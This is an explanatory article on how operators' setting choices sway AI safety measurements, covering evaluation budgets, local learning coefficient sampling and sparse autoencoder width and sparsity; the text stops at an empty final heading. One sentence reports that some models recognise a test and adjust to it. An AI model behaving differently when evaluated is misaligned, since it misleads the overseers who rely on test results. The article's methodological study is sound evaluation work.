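# AI safety measurements that depend on expert tuning, and who can be trusted to run them

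## What a safety measurement is and where the operator's choices enter

A safety measurement is a procedure that produces a number or a statement people use to judge an AI model's risk. The result might be a score on a set of hacking exercises, or an account of which parts of the model produce a certain behaviour. Somebody has to make choices before the procedure can run, and those choices can decide the result. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, examined how GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, predicts which person's name should finish a sentence. Many combinations of published settings pointed to the model's early layers (the first stages of its computation), while many equally respectable combinations pointed to the late ones.

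### Behaviour and internals

The default approach is behavioural evaluation, which means giving the model some input and scoring its output. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models, described the main kinds in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published before it changed its name from AI Safety Institute in February 2025. The cheapest kind is an automated set of questions, often marked by a second language model. In agent evaluations, the model gets tools and works through a multi-step task, such as finding a hidden string of text on a target computer. In expert red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. Human uplift studies compare people who have the model with people who have only, for example, a search engine. An automated test takes a few days, while the most thorough round of testing can take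 several weeks.

Interpretability methods examine a model's internals. A neural network turns its input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps, and the intermediate numbers are called activations. Anyone who has a copy of the model can record them. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect some property, such as deception, from the activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few items, called latents, from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each latent stands for something a person can name. A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that researchers think produce one behaviour. The local learning coefficient (LLC) concerns the model's parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. It describes how fast the volume of near-optimal parameters around the trained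 model shrinks as the permitted loss (the model's error on its data) decreases. Researchers use it as a measure of complexity.

The case for examining a model's internals is that behavioural tests can mislead. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that test questions leak into training data, that a model can reach right answers by shortcuts that fail elsewhere, and that some models recognise a test and adjust to it. They also concede that it is largely untested whether understanding a model helps make it safer.

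All of these methods have hyperparameters, or settings, that must be chosen before the procedure is run. The operator is whoever chooses the settings and runs the measurement. Some settings are numbers, like the size of an SAE's dictionary or the "temperature" that governs how much randomness goes into a model's answers. Others are not, like the wording of a prompt. One complete set of choices is a specification. *Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), a guide for researchers in several disciplines, gives the example of an analysis with four decisions that have three, two, three and two options, which makes 36 specifications. It calls a specification defensible if an analyst could reasonably justify it to peer reviewers as the only one used. The test applies to the whole combination, because options that make sense separately may not make sense together.

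Developers use the results of safety measurements to decide whether to release a model and whether its safeguards are strong enough, and some companies may come to rely on interpretability for the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires. AISI has worked on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that should trigger some action, to fix in advance which test results count as crossing one. Those results can depend on the test's settings. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* warns that a model that looks safely below a threshold in a short test could pass it in a longer one. One safety framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) commits its company to treating any one-time test of capability as a lower bound.

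Operators come in several kinds. Developers test their own models and have the fullest access and the most direct stake in the outcome. Commercial evaluators test models for paying clients. One is Irregular, the security company that ran hacking tests alongside AISI. Non-profits such as METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) test models as part of a public mission. Academics develop many of the interpretability methods and mostly apply them to models that anyone can download. Government institutes, such as AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models on behalf of the state and can bring national security expertise.

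These groups do not yet share a settled way of working. Early in 2026, the US standards agency NIST wrote in a request for comments, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation were "only beginning to emerge". Later that year, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, issued common guidance in its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). According to AISI, the network's concerns include how to keep evaluations comparable, both in the settings used to generate a model's answers and in the criteria for scoring them.

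### Reliability and validity

A measurement can be unreliable, invalid, or both. For example, a blood pressure cuff that is too small for the patient's arm gives a reading that is too high. If one nurse uses the small cuff and another uses the right one, they get different readings for the same patient. The measurement is unreliable because it does not give the same answer when another person repeats it, or when somebody repeats it under another defensible specification. If the clinic has only small cuffs, the nurses agree every time, but every large patient's reading is too high. The measurement is then reliable but still not valid, because it does not capture what the nurses say it captures.

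Standardising a setting makes operators agree, which is useful, but their agreement is no evidence that the setting is right. It is safer to infer a problem from disagreement, because if two operators get contradictory answers to the same question, either at least one answer is wrong or the question was less definite than it looked.

In this field, "reliability" can also describe a model. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for the share of attempts in which a model solves a task that it can solve at all. A reliable measurement can show that a model is unreliable in this sense.

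### Four ways a setting can matter

Settings do not all matter for the same reason, and the reason determines what a careful operator can do about them.

Sometimes the quantity has a true value, and a bad setting makes the measurement wrong. The LLC is one such quantity, because its mathematical definition gives every trained model a specific value. Nobody can compute that value directly for a large network, so operators estimate it with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a sampler that moves around the trained parameters in noisy steps. If the steps are too large, the sampler leaves the region it should explore, and if they are too small, it barely moves in the time available. Either way the estimate is wrong, like the reading from the small cuff. The operator's skill matters a lot here because there is a true value to estimate.

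With SAEs and circuits, there may be no single right answer. An operator who trains an SAE has to choose how many latents the dictionary will hold. A small dictionary might have one latent for dogs where a larger one has a latent for each of several breeds, and it is hard to call either one mistaken. The problem is more fundamental for circuits. Mahale's study starts from an argument by Maxime Méloux and colleagues that a behaviour need not have a unique explanation, even by the field's own criteria for a good one. If several circuits pass every test, even an expert cannot tell which is the true one, but an operator can measure how much the answer varies and report it.

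A setting can also change what the procedure detects. To train a deception probe, the operator collects examples of a model being honest and examples of it being dishonest. If all the dishonest examples come from role play, the probe may learn to recognise role play. Another operator with other examples gets a detector of something else and gives it the same name. Short and colleagues describe a parallel from psychology, where researchers score a detection task either by the share of correct answers or by a quantity called d′, which corrects for a person's general readiness to say yes:

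d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. Suppose nine statements in ten are lies, and a listener who pays no attention answers "lie" nine times in ten at random. That listener is right 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), yet d′ is zero, because the hit rate and the false-alarm rate are both 90%. Both scores are correct and common in published work, but accuracy measures how often the listener is right, while d′ measures how well the listener distinguishes lies from true statements. More tuning will not settle which of these a safety claim depends on.

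In the last case, the result is a curve, and the operator's setting picks a point on it. This is usual in elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do. The operator gives the model a harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control loop that let it act, and an inference budget, the amount of computation it may use on a task. Operators usually count the budget in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* treats capability as a curve over this budget. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the score is only a lower bound. McFadyen and colleagues compare a test on a small budget to examining a human expert under severe time pressure. When a setup leaves a model scoring below what it could achieve, this is called under-elicitation.

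The best point on such a curve depends on the question. McFadyen and colleagues note that the expensive end is useful for judging what well-funded actors could do with a model, and the cheap end for judging misuse by people with few resources. An operator may also choose a low point on purpose. AISI capped one series of hacking tests at 2.5 million tokens per task because, without the cap, the models succeeded too often for the tests to measure how long a task they could complete. AISI did this knowing that the cap understates what the models can do.

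Real methods mix these cases. Once a performance curve flattens, the plateau is much like a true value, and a small budget is not enough to reach it. A badly trained SAE is bad at any width. Some of the disagreement over circuits may also arise because operators use different criteria. One common criterion is whether the circuit can reproduce the behaviour alone, and another is whether the behaviour disappears without it.

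### Researcher degrees of freedom

Psychologists faced the same problem earlier. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) used a term that is still in use, "researcher degrees of freedom", meaning the decisions about when to stop collecting data, which observations to drop, which groups to compare and what to control for. In about 30 articles on reaction times, they found that the cut-off for discarding a response as "too slow" ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds, and that some researchers used a different kind of rule. None of these cut-offs is necessarily wrong, so a researcher can justify any of them.

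To show how far this freedom goes, they ran an experiment that produced an impossible result from genuine data and legitimate statistical methods. Twenty students listened either to "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or to an instrumental piece, and then gave their dates of birth. After the researchers adjusted for the fathers' ages, the students who had heard the Beatles were almost a year and a half younger than the others, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.040).

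Simmons and colleagues then simulated experiments in which there was no effect to find. By convention, such an experiment should give a false positive 5% of the time. When a researcher could choose between two outcome measures or their average, the rate was 9.5%. Adding ten more observations per group when the first test failed gave 7.7%. Freedom over whether to control for gender gave 11.7%, and freedom to drop one of three experimental conditions gave 12.6%. With all four freedoms combined, the rate was 61%. This doesn't require dishonesty. Simmons and colleagues attribute it to real ambiguity about the best choice, combined with the desire for a particular result. In a test for dangerous capabilities, the operator may well want to find nothing, and a modest budget or a plain harness is an easy choice to defend.

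Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, proposed running every defensible version of an analysis and reporting all the results. They applied this to two published experiments on fertility and religious belief. The original researchers had found that single women reported being less religious at the fertile point of their cycle, and women in relationships more religious. For the first experiment, they had to decide which days count as fertile (five options), how to predict the next period (two), who counts as single (three), and whether to exclude women for irregular cycles (three) or uncertain dates (two). Of the 180 possible combinations, 60 are inconsistent, and seven of the remaining 120 gave a significant result. In the second experiment, 88 of 210 did, which is harder to interpret because the conclusion depends on which options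 one finds convincing.

Writing down the analysis plan in advance prevents a researcher from choosing settings after seeing the results, but readers still see only one specification and learn nothing about the others.

The result of a multiverse analysis also depends on which specifications go into it. Short and colleagues, following Marco Del Giudice and Steven Gangestad, distinguish defensible specifications from equivalent ones, which are interchangeable on a stated criterion, such as measuring the same thing. For circuits and SAE dictionaries, where nobody knows the right settings, the spread is probably the most informative result, and Mahale's study is a multiverse analysis of this sort. For probes, the spread can mislead because it may pool detectors of different things. The spread of scores along a performance curve mostly reflects how wide a range of budgets the analyst included,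 so the curve itself is more useful. For quantities with a true value, a caveat from Steegen and colleagues applies: where one option is clearly the best, variation across the others is uninformative. The operator therefore has to recognise and discard an LLC estimate from a sampler with a badly chosen step size, rather than count it as one defensible answer among many.

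## Sampler settings in estimates of the local learning coefficient

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) defined the LLC for neural networks in *The Local Learning Coefficient* and built the estimator that later studies use. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) note in *From Global to Local* that changes in the LLC during training tend to coincide with changes in what the model does. For safety researchers, a sudden change could therefore be a sign of a new ability that nobody had thought to test for.

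### Volume scaling

Take a trained model whose parameters w₀ sit at a minimum of the loss L. Allow the loss to exceed that minimum by a small amount δ, and ask how much of the surrounding parameter space stays within the limit. As δ shrinks towards zero, this volume V follows the law

V(δ) ≈ c · δ^λ · (−log δ)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the LLC, c is a constant, and m is a whole number. When m is 1, the logarithm disappears and only the power of δ remains.

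With a single parameter and L(w) = w², the permitted region runs from −√δ to √δ. Its length is 2√δ, so λ is 1/2. With L(w) = w⁴, the length is 2δ^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. The second curve is flatter at the bottom, which leaves more room near the minimum. In this sense, a lower LLC means a simpler model. Lau and colleagues also describe λ as roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters when one halves an already small permitted error.

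If the loss curves upwards in every direction, λ is d/2, where d is the number of parameters. Neural networks have many directions in which the parameters can change with little or no effect on the output, and these bring λ below d/2. Computing λ exactly requires resolution of singularities, a technique from algebraic geometry that is infeasible for most networks.

### The estimator and its settings

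Operators therefore estimate λ from an average. Suppose a sampler visits points near w₀ with probability proportional to exp(−nβL(w)), where n is the number of training examples and β is a setting known as the inverse temperature. (This is a different setting from the temperature that governs a language model's answers.) By the volume law with m = 1, the amount of space at excess loss δ is proportional to δ^(λ−1). Weighting that by exp(−nβδ) gives a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ). Multiplying the average excess loss by nβ then recovers λ:

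λ̂ = nβ (E[L(w)] − L(w₀))

To collect the points, the operator starts SGLD at w₀ and repeats this update:

w_new = w − (ε/2) · [nβ · g(w) + γ(w − w₀)] + √ε · η

Here g(w) is the gradient of the loss on a random batch of training examples, and η is noise drawn anew at each step from a standard normal distribution. The gradient term pushes the parameters towards lower loss, the γ term pulls them back towards w₀, and the noise keeps them moving.

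The step size ε sets the length of each move and the amount of noise. The localisation strength γ keeps the sampler near w₀, since the LLC describes one neighbourhood and an unrestrained sampler could drift into another. A larger nβ also keeps the sampler close and reduces the bias of the estimate, but it slows exploration. Lau and colleagues set β to 1/log n on theoretical grounds, which makes nβ about 72,000 for a million examples. Chain length is the number of updates, and operators usually discard an initial stretch called the burn-in. Small batches take less compute per update, but their noisy gradients add randomness beyond the noise the method requires.

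Because the formula multiplies by nβ, small errors in the loss become large errors in the LLC. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) demonstrates this on L(w) = w² with nβ at 10,000. When Cai replaced the true minimum loss with the lowest noisy reading along the sampler's path, which was off by about 0.001, the estimate was 11 instead of about 0.5. Even perfect sampling leaves some error at a finite nβ. For the two-parameter loss u²v², whose LLC is also 0.5, Cai calculated that an exact sampler under the same conditions would give 0.43.

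### A model with one parameter

The case L(w) = w² is simple enough to work out in full. To keep the algebra short, let the localising term be a factor exp(−γw²) in the sampling distribution, which makes the pull towards w₀ = 0 twice as strong as in the update above. An exact sampler then draws w from a distribution proportional to exp(−aw²), where a = nβ + γ. This is a normal distribution with variance 1/(2a), so the average of w² is 1/(2a) and the estimate is

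λ̂ = nβ / (2(nβ + γ))

When γ is tiny compared with nβ, this is the correct 1/2. When γ equals nβ, it is 1/4.

SGLD moves in finite steps, so it samples only approximately. The gradient of aw² is 2aw, so each update multiplies w by (1 − εa) and adds noise of variance ε. The long-run variance V satisfies V = (1 − εa)²V + ε, which gives V = 1/(2a(1 − εa/2)). The finite step therefore divides the exact estimate by (1 − εa/2). With γ near zero and εa = 1, the estimate doubles to 1. At εa = 2, the variance grows without limit.

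A chain that is too short has the opposite effect. The sampler starts at the minimum, where the excess loss is zero, and after t updates the variance has reached a fraction 1 − (1 − εa)^(2t) of its final value. With εa = 0.01, the variance reaches 18% of its final value after ten updates and 87% after a hundred.

| Settings | Estimate (true value 0.5) |
|---|---|
| γ near 0, very small steps, very long chain | 0.50 |
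| γ = nβ, exact sampling | 0.25 |
| γ near 0, εa = 0.1, long chain | 0.53 |
| γ near 0, εa = 1, long chain | 1.00 |
| γ near 0, εa = 1.9, long chain | 10.00 |
| γ near 0, εa = 0.01, loss read after 10 updates | 0.09 |
| γ = nβ, εa = 1, long chain | 0.50 |

Cai simulated this same model. At the equivalent of εa = 0.1, the formula predicts 0.526 and the simulation gave 0.528. At εa = 0.2, the formula predicts 0.556 and the simulation gave 0.555.

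In the last row of the table, localisation that is too strong halves the estimate and a step size that is too large doubles it, so the errors cancel and the estimate is correct. An operator who tunes until the estimate looks right could choose these settings, which would then fail on the next model.

Operators judge a chain largely by its loss trace, the plot of loss against the number of updates. When εa = 1, each position is independent of the one before, so the trace is flat from the start, but it sits at twice the right height. Theory rules out the resulting estimate in this example because the LLC cannot exceed d/2, which is 1/2 for one parameter. In a large network whose true LLC is far below d/2, a doubled estimate would pass that check.

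The definition of γ also varies between studies. Lau and colleagues write the localising factor as exp(−γw²/2), under which γ = nβ would give an estimate of 1/3 rather than 1/4. Hitchcock and Hoogland omit the factor of 1/2 in their text, but their pseudocode matches the version that includes it. Someone who copied the value of γ from one study into another's formula could change the estimate without knowing it.

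### How much real estimates move

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) tested this sensitivity in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*. They study grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later, often abruptly, learns the general rule. Their small networks learn addition modulo a prime number, such as 53. Varying only γ and the step size for a single trained network changed the estimates by orders of magnitude. On a logarithmic scale, the estimate followed γ in a roughly straight line.

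They had derived a formula for the true LLC of such networks, but this sensitivity made it hard to compare directly with the estimates. Instead, they tested whether the estimates rose in proportion to the network's width and to the prime, and found that the estimates did. They kept the sampler's settings fixed across all runs and treated the absolute values as correct only up to an unknown scale.

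The one-parameter model suggests why γ can matter so much. Suppose the loss is hw², where h sets the steepness of the valley. The true LLC is 1/2 for any positive h. Under Cullen and colleagues' convention for γ and their baseline settings of nβ = 30 and γ = 5, exact sampling would give an estimate of 0.46 for h = 1 but only 0.05 for h = 0.01. The localising pull removes almost all of the shallow direction's contribution to the estimate, and a large network can have many shallow directions.

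Differences in steepness also make the step size hard to choose, because the same step size applies in every direction. If it is small enough to give εa = 0.1 in one direction, then εa is 0.0001 in a direction a thousand times shallower, where the chain takes about 15,000 updates to reach 95% of its final variance.

### A benchmark with known answers

Hitchcock and Hoogland used deep linear networks to test which samplers cope with this. A deep linear network multiplies its input by several matrices in a row, with no nonlinear step between them, so it can only compute what a single matrix could. Its loss landscape is still complicated because many different sets of matrices have the same product. Miki Aoyagi published an exact formula for the learning coefficient of these networks in 2024, which lets researchers check the estimates against the correct values.

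They generated random networks in four size classes, from about 100,000 to 100 million parameters, with 100 learning problems in each class. They compared five samplers over a range of step sizes. They fixed γ at 1 and ran each chain for 50,000 updates, discarding the first 90%. Every sampler's average error was close to zero at some step size. For plain SGLD, however, a significant fraction of the runs at those step sizes failed numerically and returned no estimate. An average over only the completed runs would look accurate but hide these failures.

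Two variants did better over a wider range of step sizes. Both adjust the step for each parameter according to the size of its recent gradients, taking shorter steps in steeper directions. One borrows this adjustment from RMSProp, a common training algorithm, and the other from Adam, a related algorithm. Their accuracy was similar, but above a certain step size, the RMSProp version gave estimates orders of magnitude above the theoretical maximum of d/2, and its loss traces showed large spikes. The Adam version got worse gradually, and its traces showed no obvious sign that the step was too large.

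Hitchcock and Hoogland count the abrupt failure as an advantage, and for a safety measurement they are surely right, because an operator who sees an impossible number will retune but will report a wrong number that looks plausible. Plain SGLD can fail in either way. In the one-parameter model, it diverges at εa = 2 and settles on the wrong value at εa = 1.

A sampler that succeeds on the benchmark may not succeed elsewhere. Hitchcock and Hoogland acknowledge that deep linear networks represent only one kind of degenerate landscape. They also tried the samplers on a small language model, where the RMSProp version again gave more consistent estimates, but nobody knows that model's true local learning coefficient. The existing proofs that SGLD converges assume that the gradient does not grow too fast far from the minimum, and Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that deep linear networks with more than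 one layer violate this assumption. The sampler has been observed to work near the minimum, but nobody has yet explained why.

### How experts tune the sampler

Lau and colleagues' tuning guide, which draws mostly on their own experience with deep linear networks, treats the step size as the most important setting. They recommend a check from a related sampler that accepts or rejects each proposed step according to its numerical error. SGLD accepts every step, but the operator can still compute the probability that the other sampler would have accepted it. The recommended average is between 0.90 and 0.95. In the one-parameter model with εa = 1, the average is about 0.82, so this check detects an error that isn't visible in the loss trace.

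The preprint of the guide mistakenly recommends a larger step when acceptance falls below the range. It also explains that low acceptance means too much numerical error, which calls for a smaller step. An experienced operator would notice the mistake at once, but a newcomer who followed the instruction would make the estimate worse.

The advice on chain length is to continue until the loss trace is flat, since even a slow upward slope can mean a serious underestimate. Lau and colleagues suggest values of γ between 1 and 10. A negative estimate means the sampler has reached a lower loss than the one at w₀, either because w₀ was not near a minimum or because the chain left the region around w₀.

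These choices do not carry over from one model to another. Lau and colleagues reduced the step size from 5 × 10⁻⁷ for networks of about a thousand parameters to 2 × 10⁻⁸ for networks of 100 million, and ran five times as many updates on the larger networks. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) reports step sizes from 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻³ across five experiments.

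Many operators also run the estimator over a grid of step sizes and other settings, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, and choose a point on a plateau, where the estimate barely changes. This makes sense in the one-parameter model, where moderate changes to γ, εa or the chain length make almost no difference as long as γ stays far below nβ, εa stays far below 1 and the chain is long enough. But a plateau can mislead, because if the step is so small that the sampler hardly moves, the estimate stays near zero whatever else the operator changes. There may also be no plateau, as in Cullen and colleagues' results, where the estimate kept changing with γ.

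Another approach is to borrow settings from a model whose LLC is known. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes sweeping the sampler settings on a deep linear network to find the range that reproduces the true value. The paper then uses the same sampler to estimate a different quantity, the influence of individual training examples.

Researchers still make much of this judgement by eye. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, used the RMSProp sampler to measure how a network responds to changes in its data. They swept the step size, nβ and γ at several stages of training and inspected the loss traces. They rejected settings if the traces had large spikes, failed to level off or were strongly correlated from one update to the next, or if independent chains levelled off at different heights.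 If no settings passed, they increased the number of updates and the batch size. They left to future work both a systematic study of how much their results depended on the chosen settings and the question of how best to tune them.

The criteria test whether the sampler is working properly, not what result it gives, which makes it harder to tune towards a desired answer. One of the researchers' measurements also correctly predicted which training data would make a network learn faster. This is good evidence of validity, but only for the settings they used.

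At larger scale, a chain can go badly wrong without crashing. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) reports a trained model with a loss of 1.38, for which the average loss along the chain was 10.56 under the documented SGLD settings. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens would give a loss of about 10.8, so the sampler had apparently destroyed most of what the model had learned. In a control run with the loss gradient removed from the update, the average was similar, at 11.59. The chain was mostly diffusing at random, and an LLC estimate from it would provide little information about the landscape around the trained model.

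Increasing γ to a million, which localises the sampler much more strongly, brought the average loss down to 1.41. This keeps the sampler near w₀, but the estimate can still be wrong, because a very large γ can determine the result in place of the loss. Running the chain once without the gradient takes little compute and can detect whether the sampler is straying from w₀. Varying γ helps to detect whether γ is determining the result.

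### Whether rankings survive

Researchers who use the LLC can reasonably reply that they seldom need its absolute value. Lau and colleagues, for example, use the same sampler settings to compare image classifiers that differ in one respect, such as the learning rate. If bad settings distort every estimate in a similar way, the ranking of models and the direction of change during training could still be correct.

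The benchmark gives this reply some support. Hitchcock and Hoogland counted how often the estimates ranked a pair of networks correctly. The RMSProp and Adam versions did well over a wide range of step sizes, including some too small to give accurate values. But the networks in each class varied a lot in depth and width, so their true LLCs probably differed more than those of neighbouring checkpoints (saved copies from training) of one model.

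Using the same sampler settings for every model does not guarantee that the estimates rank the models correctly. A model with one steep parameter (h = 1) has a true LLC of 0.5, and a model with two shallow ones (h = 0.01 each) has a true LLC of 1. With nβ = 30 and γ = 5, exact sampling gives estimates of 0.46 and 0.11, which reverses the ranking. The distortion depends on the shape of the loss landscape, which changes during training.

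In Cai's experiments, changing which loss was subtracted in the estimate reversed its trend. Cai trained five small networks to recognise handwritten digits and measured each throughout training. Between the 40th and the 100th pass through the data, the usual estimate, which subtracts the loss at w₀, rose by 121 on average. When Cai subtracted the lowest loss on the sampler's path instead, the estimate fell by 26, and it fell in all five networks. Measuring more networks would not have revealed the problem, because each version of the estimate gave consistent trends across the networks.

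Localisation could also change whether an estimate rose or fell. An alternative estimator, which uses the variance of the loss and needs no baseline, fell by 242 over the same period at the main localisation scale but rose by 76 when Cai let the sampler range four times as far. Much of that variance came from the random choice of evaluation batches. After Cai subtracted this noise, the estimate rose on average at all four scales tested, by amounts ranging from 6 to 101. Cai does not treat these figures as estimates of the true LLC, because a checkpoint in the middle of training need not be at a minimum. But tracking a model through training, the use most relevant to safety, involves such checkpoints.

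A claim about a trend is therefore credible if the operator shows that the trend persists across the range of healthy sampler settings. Cullen and colleagues found that the LLC fell during grokking across different primes, network widths and training settings, which is encouraging. But they held the sampler's settings fixed, so they did not test whether the fall depends on them.

All of these studies use the LLC and its sampler for research. For example, *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the method to models that learn from rewards. None uses an LLC estimate to audit a model or decide whether to release it. An auditor who wanted to set a limit on the LLC would also have to specify the sampler, its settings and the baseline, since a developer could otherwise meet the limit by increasing γ.

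## Width, sparsity and random seed in sparse autoencoders

Unlike an LLC estimate, an SAE's dictionary may have no true answer to compare it with, although many researchers hoped it would. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) recalls the idea that a full list of a model's features might let people check that "a model will never lie". A feature is a property that the model itself represents, and a latent is an SAE unit meant to capture one.

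An SAE has two halves. The encoder converts an activation vector x into a list of latent values z, and the decoder converts z back into an approximation of x:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training sets the weights W and b. The function σ turns most of the values into zeros and leaves none of them negative. Each latent has its own direction in the decoder, so x̂ is a constant plus a weighted sum of the directions of the few active latents. Training minimises

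loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(z)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity among the latents, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. A popular design called TopK does not need this penalty, because it keeps the k largest latent values for each input and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK instead keeps an average of k latents per input across a batch.

The operator chooses the width, which is the number of latents, and the L0, which is the average number of latents active at once. They also pick a random seed, which sets the initial weights. Nobody has a reason to prefer one seed to another, so any finding that changes with the seed depends partly on luck.

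### Splitting, absorption and a two-feature example

When an operator widens an SAE, a broad latent may split into several narrower ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, that became three latents in a larger SAE. One responded to letters, one to digits and one to encoded ASCII text. Absorption is harder to notice. Paulo and Belrose give the example of an SAE with one latent for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". The general latent may then not activate on "lion", even though its label does not mention the exception.

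An example with two features shows why training favours such gaps. Let f₁ and f₂ be perpendicular vectors of length 1, and suppose that f₂ never occurs without f₁, so every input is either f₁ or f₁ + f₂. Suppose also that only one latent can be active at a time. The true dictionary, f₁ and f₂, reconstructs f₁ exactly but has to leave out one of the two features in f₁ + f₂, which gives a squared error of 1 on those inputs. If the mixture (f₁ + f₂)/√2 replaces f₂ in the dictionary, that latent reconstructs f₁ + f₂ exactly with a value of √2, and the error is zero on every input.

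Training therefore favors the mixed dictionary, in which the latent for f₁ does not activate whenever f₂ is present. If f₁ were deception and f₂ were deception about money, the "deception" latent would miss every lie about money.

Allowing two active latents removes the true dictionary's error without making the mixed dictionary worse. If f₂ sometimes occurs alone, the mixed dictionary does worse because it cannot reconstruct f₂ exactly. It would have to subtract f₁ from the mixture, and latent values cannot be negative. The squared errors are then:

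| Input | True dictionary, one latent | Mixed dictionary, one latent | True dictionary, two latents | Mixed dictionary, two latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| f₁ + f₂ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| f₂ | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

With one latent, the mixed dictionary still has the lower average error as long as f₁ + f₂ occurs more than half as often as f₂ alone, but with two, the true dictionary has the lower error. In this example, L0 has a correct value, and setting it too low favors the wrong features.

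### The number of active latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, showed the same effect in a larger artificial model with 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE trained with an L0 of 11 learned the true features. One trained with an L0 of 5 learned mixtures of features and had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE they built by hand from the true features and limited to the same L0 had an error of 4.88. Developers commonly compare SAE designs by reconstruction error at a given L0, which would rank the correct dictionary below the incorrect one here.

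If L0 is set too low, training can move an SAE away from the correct solution even when it starts there. In a model with five features and a true L0 of 2, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started an SAE at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8. Four of its latents each took on a component of the fifth feature, with which they were correlated. This component was negative when the correlation was negative. For example, a latent for French poetry might contain a small negative component of a Harry Potter feature because the two rarely occur together. Too high an L0 also mixed features, but many latents stayed correct, whereas too low an L0 damaged all of them.

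Nobody knows the true L0 of a real language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for indirect signs of it. In a clean dictionary, most latents are unrelated to any given input, and their directions should barely overlap with it. In the 50-feature model, this overlap was smallest at the true L0. In two small language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. SAEs with an L0 near 200 also did best on a set of more than 100 classification tasks that allow only a few latents. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100, so an operator who follows common practice may well set L0 too low.

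The figure of 200 is only a guide. At an L0 of 750, some latents in Gemma-2-2B seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed, which suggests that the best L0 differs between latents and that a single value for the whole dictionary is a compromise.

### Width

Leask and colleagues compared eight SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304. They measured the similarity of two latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, which is 1 if the directions coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. They then inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, a method they call stitching. Inserting a latent usually reduced the reconstruction error if its similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7, because it added information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the similarity was higher, the error usually rose because the SAE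 now represented the same information twice, so the researchers had to replace the related latents in the smaller SAE instead of adding to them.

The smaller SAEs were incomplete. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of those 657 responded to the phrase "make sure".

A different problem with larger SAEs is that they can learn separate latents for combinations of features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can describe a blue square with two latents, "blue" and "square". A larger one can have a latent for each of the nine combinations, so it needs only one active latent per input. Training for sparsity favours this, even though the nine latents add no new information.

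To look for such compounds, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. It had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four to represent each latent. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the meta-latents only partly account for the latents. Leask and colleagues concluded that no single width gives a complete list of indivisible features, and that operators should choose the width to suit the task.

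Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) disagree. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, they assume that a model builds each representation from a few items in a fixed set of features, and prove, under further conditions, that SAEs of increasing width recover more and more of that set, starting with the most common features. To test the theory, they trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the latents in an SAE of width 4,096 had a match in every larger SAE. Some broad latents, such as one for words starting with "a", disappeared as the width grew but came back at the largest widths.

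These results weaken the case that width is arbitrary. They also suggest that splitting is partly due to L0. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs the same L0 as the largest, the broad latent for "a" no longer disappeared. The SAEs that Leask and colleagues compared had only 35 to 44 active latents on average, and a higher L0 might have produced less splitting. But 30% of the latents at width 4,096 still did not persist, and embedding models may differ from models that generate text. The theory is also little help to someone looking for a rare feature, which a dictionary of limited width may leave out.

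### Seed and training data

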